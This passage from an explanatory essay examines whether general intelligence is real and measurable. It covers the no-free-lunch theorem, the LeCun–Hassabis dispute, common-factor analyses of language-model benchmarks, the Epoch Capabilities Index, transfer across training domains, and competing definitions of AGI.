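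Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the assumption that all datasets are equally likely fails in the real world too. If it held, almost no datasets would contain a pattern. At most one in 512 random bit strings has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, such as the names of the objects in a collection of photographs. Even counting the network and the decoding program, the result was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. That would be extremely unlikely if the labels followed no pattern.

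They also found that a single preference for simple patterns can work in unrelated subjects. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned from this data, and the researchers could prove limits on their error rates by measuring how simple the learned solutions were. GPT-3 also strongly preferred simple number sequences, and even untrained language models shared this preference.

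The datasets may not be typical of the world, since people tend to collect data when they expect to find something in it. A shared preference for simplicity is also much less than shared knowledge. But the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't prevent one learner from doing well at a wide range of real tasks, because nobody needs to learn most of the problems Wolpert averages over.

### LeCun and Hassabis

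In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers resumed the argument about general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the many possible sequences of moves.

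Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and the large models behind today's AI as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. He also said it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

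Hassabis was right to separate the two ideas, but his own argument blurs them again, because learning "anything computable" covers every task a computer could do, which is a universal standard. The comparison with Turing machines also doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent. An old home computer could run any program if it had enough memory and time, yet nobody considers it generally intelligent, because someone else has to write the programs. A system with unlimited time may also be able to learn just by trying one possibility after another, and Legg and Hutter point out that solving a problem this way might not take much intelligence.

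His point about inventions is better evidence of breadth, since those inventions exist. But a great many people produced them over centuries. Like Aaronson's community of fast geniuses, they show that humans as a group have very broad competence, but they don't establish how general any one person's intelligence is.

### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

LeCun developed his case in the February 2026 paper he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They discuss Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, as an example of how well a human can adapt to chess. Yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards, that people in general are bad at chess, and that humans can't adapt well to many tasks outside the range that evolution prepared them for.

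The comparison with computers shows that human ability has limits. But Carlsen is bad at chess only if "good" means "close to the best that any system can do". By that definition, an excellent chess program could become bad without any change in how it plays, because somebody wrote a better one. Being general doesn't require being the best, either. A decathlete who would lose to a specialist in each of the ten events can still be a good all-round athlete.

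Chess is also an odd example of human intelligence having a narrow range. People didn't evolve to play it, but millions have learned to play far better than someone who moves at random. This suggests people can adapt to at least some tasks that had nothing to do with survival.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that it makes no difference whether the brain is approximately a Turing machine. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. The claim about the tiny fraction is certainly true. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of 50 yes/no facts has to cover about 10¹⁵ combinations of facts. A typical rule follows no pattern, so writing it down would take about 140 terabytes. No brain could learn most of these rules.

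However, the same is true of any system with finite memory. By this measure, a person, a chess program and a thermostat can all handle practically none of the possible problems, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It gives patternless rules the same weight as useful ones, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Counting possible functions doesn't show whether people can learn most of the tasks that someone might have a reason to do.

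Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI. They say that a definition covering every task isn't feasible because no algorithm is the best at everything and finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But Legg and Hutter's score doesn't require an agent to be the best at everything or to treat all tasks equally. For example, if each task had half the weight of the one before, the first ten would have 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Energy spent on one task can also help with related tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but add that dissimilar tasks can interfere with one another when a single network learns them all.

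If a definition covers only some tasks, they object that calling it general is inconsistent. No definition can satisfy both demands, since every definition covers either all tasks or only some. This dilemma arises only if "general" means "universal", and Hassabis objected to equating the two. The words differ in ordinary use too, since a general practitioner treats many illnesses and refers patients to specialists for the rest.

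### Measuring how well a system learns

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as an alternative. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills, which avoids having to test the system on an endless list of skills it might already have.

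The definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by limiting the tasks to those that humans can do or that have utility. Changing the requirement from performing to learning doesn't avoid it, because the theorem is about learners. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that others can decide between economic value, agreement in society and other criteria. Until somebody decides, two researchers could disagree about whether a system qualifies even if they agree on everything it can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise other definitions for depending on human abilities, but the first half of their own does the same.

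They also argue that a single system that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry is unlikely to do either as well as a specialist. Pinker made a similar point about driving and babysitting. They cite AlphaFold, a program built to predict protein shapes, which was far more accurate than earlier methods. Its accuracy is a good reason to build specialists, but it doesn't show that one system couldn't do both jobs well enough to be useful. They accept that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself.

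Learning speed alone can also be misleading, because engineers can build in knowledge beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen scope of tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, takes this into account. It also includes generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test departs from what the system has already met. In simplified form, with "priors" for the knowledge a system starts with:

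credit for a task = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is its average credit over the tasks in the scope, with more valuable tasks weighted more heavily. Suppose two people reach the same standard in a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 200. The first gets more credit, unless she already knew a very similar game. If the test only repeats hands that both have played, the generalisation difficulty is zero and neither gets any credit.

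Legg and Hutter's score also favours fast learners, because they start earning rewards sooner, but it makes no deduction for knowledge that an engineer has built in. Chollet's formula makes that deduction, so it is a better measure of general learning ability. But he too measures its quantities by the length of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He also has to choose which tasks to include. He grants that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms, but it is one only if "general" has to mean covering every task.

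### Capability and how evenly it is spread

An average score over a range of tasks can hide large gaps. To reveal them, a tester can sort the tasks by difficulty and work out what share of them a system solves at each level. On a graph, these shares form a curve. The area under it is the system's capability, C. Generality depends on how closely the system comes to solving everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, counting each level of difficulty equally, then

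spread = √(C × (2H − C)), and generality = 1 / spread

Suppose the difficulty of tasks runs from 0 to 10, and three systems each solve half of them.

| System | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

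An ordinary test would give all three systems 50 per cent. If half the tasks at each difficulty level are chess problems and half are babysitting problems, the middle system could be a specialist that solves every chess problem and fails every babysitting problem. A system can be very general without being very capable. One that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has infinite generality, although it can do only the simplest tasks.

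This measure describes a single system, so unlike *g* it doesn't need a population whose scores vary. But it needs a scale of difficulty, and different tasks are hard for people and machines. On a scale based on human effort, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is harder than recognising a cat, so a pocket calculator solves a hard task and fails an easy one. On a scale based on the number of computing steps, the order might reverse, and the calculator would then look more general. The result also depends on which tasks the tester includes, as with every other measure.

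### Is the choice of tasks arbitrary?

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing a range of tasks, but their measure still requires that choice, in the form of a reference machine. A claim that a system is generally intelligent is therefore incomplete until somebody says which tasks it covers and how much each one counts. Pinker noticed that calling a basketball strategy smart is similarly incomplete without stating the goals and rules, and a range of tasks is a longer list of such goals and rules.

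One agent can be plainly better than another only if we leave some environments out of the comparison. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Even an agent that does nothing is unbeaten in this sense, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the other's.

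Within a limited range of tasks, such as basketball, babysitting and cooking, a person who is better than another at every task ranks higher however much each one counts. When each person is better at some tasks, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose Ann scores 80 at basketball and 40 at babysitting, while Ben scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, Ann leads by 60 to 55. If babysitting counts for 70 per cent, Ben leads by 57 to 52. Neither ranking is more correct in general, but parents looking for a babysitter who can also coach their children have good reason to prefer the second. Their choice of weights would be arbitrary if they had no such reason, or if they chose them after seeing the scores so that Ben would win.

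## Do the abilities of AI models rise together and carry over?

Ann and Ben's ranking depended on the weights because each was better at a different task. If good basketball players were nearly always good babysitters too, parents could rank candidates without deciding how much each task should count. AI language models come close to this, since one that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at law and programming. The models may use the same capacities for all three subjects, or their developers may have put more work into all three.

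### A common factor among models

To look for a common factor, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, as the mental tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale the columns to have the same average and spread, and calculate the correlation between each pair. Then they find the first principal component, as psychologists do with people's scores. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the variation is

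share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.2 give a share of 36 per cent, and five that correlate at 0.875 give 90 per cent.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests covering subjects such as mathematics, history, law and medicine. The correlations between tests averaged 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical for people. But one factor alone fitted the scores poorly, and their final model needed a second factor for knowledge and reading. They suggested that the correlations were so high partly because the tests were very reliable and fairly alike. None of the tests measured spatial ability, for example.

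Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had further training to follow instructions. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variation in the models' scores on eight benchmarks. The first was a weighted average of all eight, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues also report that *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) needed three factors to account for 82 per cent of the variation in another set of tests.

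Two studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed ten widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analysed five that cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
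| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Common factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | First principal component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Common factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | First principal component |

The two kinds of share aren't strictly comparable, but all four figures exceed the 40 to 60 per cent usually found in people.

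Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened since developers began to build models that specialise in reasoning, but accepts that there are too few recent models to confirm this. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. If four models had completely random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60 per cent of the variation on average, so we can't tell from the later figure whether the factor has weakened.

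*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions captured most of the variation in a larger table of public scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. This suggests that one dimension isn't quite enough. A few of a model's scores could predict much of the rest, but the predictions were unreliable for models unlike any other in the table.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, this agreement motivated the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

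The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. It uses a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 39 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second, while a model at 150 should score about 59 and 72 per cent.

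A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index doesn't show that models have a single general ability, because its formula assumes one number is enough. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a number in between. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what the index leaves out by applying principal component analysis to newer benchmarks in its data. The first component captured only about half the variation, perhaps because these benchmarks were more varied and included office work, video and computer games. The analysis also had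 to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The post calls this component "Claudiness" and suggests it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming.

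Separate indices for each subject show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general index implied, though the mathematics gap was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at one subject than at another, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

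The post on Claudiness describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

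### Larger models get more of everything

Differences in AI developers' budgets could create a common factor, just as richer households did by buying better programs for every slot in their boxes. A developer with a larger budget can train a larger model on more mathematics, law and code, which will raise all the model's scores even if it handles each subject separately.

Comparing models from different years also raises the correlations between test scores, because newer models benefit from better methods and developers optimise them for known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites one measure that covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models so many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

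Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the number of pieces of text in the training data. Ruan and colleagues compared models within families, whose members differ in size but have similar training recipes. In each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in that component. Models from different families could score quite differently with the same amount of compute.

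Size alone doesn't seem to explain the common factor. If two tests correlate at *r* with each other and at *a* with size, their correlation among models of equal size is

(r − a²) / (1 − a²)

In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. If every test also correlated with size at 0.54, controlling for size would lower the average correlation between tests only from 0.73 to about 0.62. For size to explain the whole correlation, each test would have to correlate with it at about 0.85. But the number of parameters doesn't account for how much text the models learned from or how good it was, so this calculation can't rule out the effect of training as a whole.

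Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of parameter count from scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He considers the dominant factor in the original scores a proxy for size, although size accounted for less than half the variation in that factor. When he included size in his statistical model and also rescaled the scores, the dominant factor split into two of similar strength, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent of the tasks' shared variation. But rescaling without including size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the rescaling probably caused the split.

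A better comparison would use models trained with equal compute and released at about the same time. If the models that were better at mathematics were still better at history, differences in compute couldn't be the reason, but better data or engineering could. The ideal experiment would therefore train many models with the same budget and method, and randomly vary how much text each one got on each subject. Models that got more mathematics would then get less history, so if the two abilities were completely separate, models that were better at mathematics should tend to be worse at history. This trade-off should be weaker or even reversed if training in one subject also helped the other.

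*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained small models on different collections of text with the same number of words. In all 20 comparisons, models trained on one collection did better on a grammar benchmark than matching models trained on Britannica articles. The choice of training text therefore affects scores even when the number of words is fixed, but two collections and a few small models aren't enough to estimate a common factor.

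Comparing only models trained with equal compute could also remove too much. If additional training improves a process that every task uses, the comparison removes differences in that process too. A common factor could then disappear even though all the processing was shared, as with the thousand identical copies in the earlier example. Familiarity with a test is easier to deal with. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) suggests training every model on the task before comparing them, because one model may outrank another just from having had more exposure to that kind of task.

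### Training on one subject and testing on another

Training experiments avoid much of this confounding because researchers can test the same model before and after training. They also test for Epoch's deep world more directly, because practice that improves a general ability should help with subjects the model didn't practise.

Researchers mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

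*Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a model on two simple games using reinforcement learning, then tested it on mathematics. In Snake, the player steers a snake around a grid, while Rotation involves turning three-dimensional objects. Snake mainly improved answers to questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation improved answers about angles and lengths. Training on both games improved every category of mathematical reasoning tested. Most of these results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, since players need coordinates to move around a grid and angles to rotate an object, but the connection between Snake and algebraic expressions is less clear.

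The answers also grew longer during training, which the paper presents as a sign of better reasoning. Some of the improvement in mathematics might come from a general habit of writing out more steps, but that wouldn't easily explain why the two games helped with different kinds of questions.

*GlyphBench* (2026) also trained models on games, displayed as text characters. The models improved on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems, and in the main experiment did better than models trained on mathematics or code. The mathematics and code models were in effect an active control group, so the comparison suggests that the games contributed something beyond the effects of any demanding practice. It doesn't show which part of playing them mattered.

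Transfer from mathematics seems to depend on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 downloadable models that did well on mathematics benchmarks. Only some were also better at other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size, design or training data. These models differed in many ways, but the pattern held when the paper trained models only on mathematics questions, with reinforcement learning producing gains in other subjects and supervised fine-tuning producing none.

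*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), however, compared several subjects used in reinforcement learning and found mathematics among the least transferable, although developers rely on it most. It therefore proposed a training schedule that gives mathematics less weight. Both papers could be right, since training on mathematics might help with other subjects, but less than training on something else would.

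### When one subject harms another

Training can also make a model worse at subjects it didn't practise. In *Play to Generalize*, supervised fine-tuning on data from Snake reduced performance by 9.7 per cent in mathematical reasoning and 12.7 per cent in geometry. Reinforcement learning on the same game improved mathematics, so the decline can't have come from the game alone.

The order in which models learn subjects also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on one subject and then another. Compared with models trained only on science, models trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science, while models trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher.

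People, by contrast, can usually spend a month on chess without losing much of their arithmetic. The harm suggests that training in one subject alters something the model also uses for the other. Like interference between two tasks a person does at once, this may be a sign of shared processing, but what the two subjects share might be superficial. A model trained to imitate short answers in a game might start giving short answers to geometry questions, even though its knowledge of geometry was intact. To tell whether this had happened, researchers would need to look inside the model, as in the circuit studies, or check whether a few examples of proper geometry answers restored its score.

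### New abilities and existing ones

These gains look much larger than the far transfer found in people, which was close to zero in the studies with active control groups. But a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of mathematical text before it is trained on Snake. Training on the game may therefore improve its use of mathematical ability it already has, which researchers call eliciting an ability rather than creating one.

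People in training studies had also learned mathematics and reasoning at school, but most understood that they were supposed to answer the test questions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may be able to solve a problem but not give the answer in the form the test requires.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much learning the answer format can raise a model's score. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 500 other mathematics problems. The original model solved only 13 per cent, mostly because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Its score rose to 55 per cent after imitation, which taught it the format, and to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the transfer to reinforcement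 learning, so transfer would account for about 10 of the 52 points gained.

Training on conversation can improve a model's mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3. Some models practised mathematics, with a program checking their answers. Others practised responding to ordinary chat prompts, with a second model rating their responses. The chat-trained models improved at mathematics and code almost as much as the mathematics-trained ones. Transfer from mathematics to open-ended tasks was weaker, because improvement on those tasks required ratings from a second model and was greater when the practice was more open-ended.

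If practising conversation improves a model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics does, most of the improvement probably isn't new mathematical knowledge. The chat-trained models serve as an active control group, so only the small difference between the two groups can be credited to mathematics practice in particular. A researcher who tested only the mathematics-trained models on code might conclude that they had learned general reasoning from mathematics, when many kinds of practice would have produced the same improvement.

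Reinforcement learning may work partly like the one-sentence hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, which helped students use a story they already remembered. If so, the model already had the knowledge it needed for each subject, and training improved how it uses that knowledge across many subjects, for example by strengthening a habit of working through a problem before answering. Such a habit would be a shared procedure, but a less impressive one than learning geometry from Snake.

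If training mainly draws out abilities a model already has, it should help little in subjects the model knows little about. *When Domains Interact* found something like this with puzzles. Models trained on puzzles solved about 30 per cent of the test puzzles, but training on other subjects improved puzzle scores little or not at all. The paper suggests this is because puzzles were rare in the models' original training text. That is only a hypothesis, and puzzles might instead have little in common with the other subjects.

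To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent a subject after the model's original training, so the model couldn't have read about it. They could train one copy of the model on games and another on ordinary conversation, teach both the answer format, and give them the same small number of lessons in the new subject. If the copy trained on games learned faster, its advantage couldn't come from stored knowledge of that subject or from knowing how to present an answer.

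## What a claim that an AI system is generally capable has to show

Public claims about general intelligence rarely come with an experiment of that kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. No one can check such a claim without knowing what kind of generality it refers to.

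OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems have reached human level. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, from a foundation Chollet co-founded, tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games.

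| Definition or test | Sense of "general" | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Broad competence | Better results than people at most kinds of paid work, with little supervision |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence | Human-level results at almost all cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly broad competence | An adult's level on all ten abilities |
| ARC-AGI-3 | General learning ability | Learning new games in about as few actions as people need |

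A system could meet any of these standards without shared processing, because the standards concern what the system does, not how it does it. Meeting one standard also doesn't imply meeting another. Astra's high score on the games in ARC-AGI-3 drew attention at its launch, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the definition in the charter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work.

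### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published their case in Nature in February 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises it and hosts a discussion, mostly among philosophers. The four start from the informal idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge other people to be generally intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four argue that we should judge machines the same way.

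In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two.

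The article assumes that humans have general intelligence, and sets aside the view that nobody has it as too remote from most discussion of AI. But LeCun holds that view, so the article gives him no reason to change his mind. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, called this the important step in the argument.

Another commenter, Will Conner, objected to how Chen and colleagues treat agency and autonomy. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it answered only when asked. Conner thought this needed much more argument.

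Pinker's view that goals come from outside the system supports the comparison with the oracle, since a player can be smart even if the coach decides whether to win or lose. But some tasks require autonomy. A babysitter who acts only on request won't check on a child who has gone unusually quiet in the next room. If general intelligence means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, then noticing what needs doing is one of those tasks, so Conner's objection has some merit.

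Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body is anthropocentric, and point out that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Daniel Story replied that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to what humans can do, and that he would count motor control among human cognitive abilities. Chen and colleagues could exclude motor control by counting the choice of a shot as cognitive and the throw as physical, but dribbling past a defender is harder to divide this way.

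Tim Maudlin raised the old objection that a large enough look-up table, like the basketball player's card, could give all the right answers without being intelligent. He argued that when we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced that behaviour. He compared this to seeing fruit in a shop, where we trust our eyes until we learn that someone is making convincing imitations.

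Maudlin is right that behaviour alone doesn't reveal the mechanism. But his objection doesn't refute a claim about broad competence alone, because a lookup table that could do every task would be broadly competent. *On the Measure of a Model* recommends making only that kind of claim. In it, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for good average performance across the three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands.

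The third engineer fails only because the story was written that way. A long enough list of numbers could describe each sport's requirements separately, and an engineer could call that list athletic intelligence. But Dhar and colleagues are right that one can measure a robot's results across many sports without assuming the results have a common source.

The amount of training a system needed matters to a claim that it has general learning ability, but not to a claim that it is broadly competent. Critics often object that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a single year. That is a good answer if they are claiming broad competence, but not if they are claiming general learning ability, because the second player learned much faster.

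### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
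| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures describe models up to 2025, and OpenAI has released several since. The figures are still a good example of an uneven profile, because no healthy adult has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

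Most of the points are for what a model can already do. Storing new memories is worth 10 points, and working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests, is worth only 1. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills on purpose, so a basketball player would get credit for planning a shot but not for making it. They say their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

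### Three ways to average

Adding scores to get a total of 57 lets ten points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. If a system scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities, for example, the two high scores offset the low one. Whether that makes sense depends on the task.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (90 + 90 + 10) / 3 | 63 |
| Geometric | Cube root of 90 × 90 × 10 | 43 |
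| Harmonic | 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) | 25 |

A balanced system with 60 on each ability gets 60 whichever average we use, so it scores lower than the uneven system on the arithmetic average and higher on the other two. The arithmetic average is reasonable if a user needs one ability at a time, since a weak ability affects only the tasks that use it. If every task needs all three abilities, the weak one limits performance on all of them, which the other averages reflect better.

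Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one of them. All three belong to a family of averages:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the *s* values are the scores on *n* abilities. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic average. The formula is undefined at 0, but its result approaches the geometric average as *p* approaches 0. Fourati calculates the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results, which is about 43 for the example. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 (its total in the version of the table he used) to 24.

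The measure depends heavily on how it treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric average zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His results correspond to a memory score of 0.0001 per cent for GPT-5. Using 1 per cent instead would raise the model's overall score from 24 to about 36, although a model with 1 per cent of an adult's ability to store memories would hardly be more useful. Raising the memory score to 30 per cent would raise the overall score to about 55, while the arithmetic average would rise only from 58 to 61.

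Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. But the benchmark and the measure use different scales, so the closeness means little. He is more convincing on the broader point that evaluators should report how the average changes with *p*, because no single number, including his own, captures general intelligence.

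### Odd failures and brilliant results

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They reject any single scale for it because there are so many goals and environments that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. They call a mind "strange" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours, and expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with mistakes few people would make.

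An odd failure doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can often make changes to an image that people don't notice but that cause a program to mislabel it. Some critics conclude that the program never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that it may be responding consistently to features that people can't see, and that we don't deny our own intelligence because optical illusions fool us. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent.

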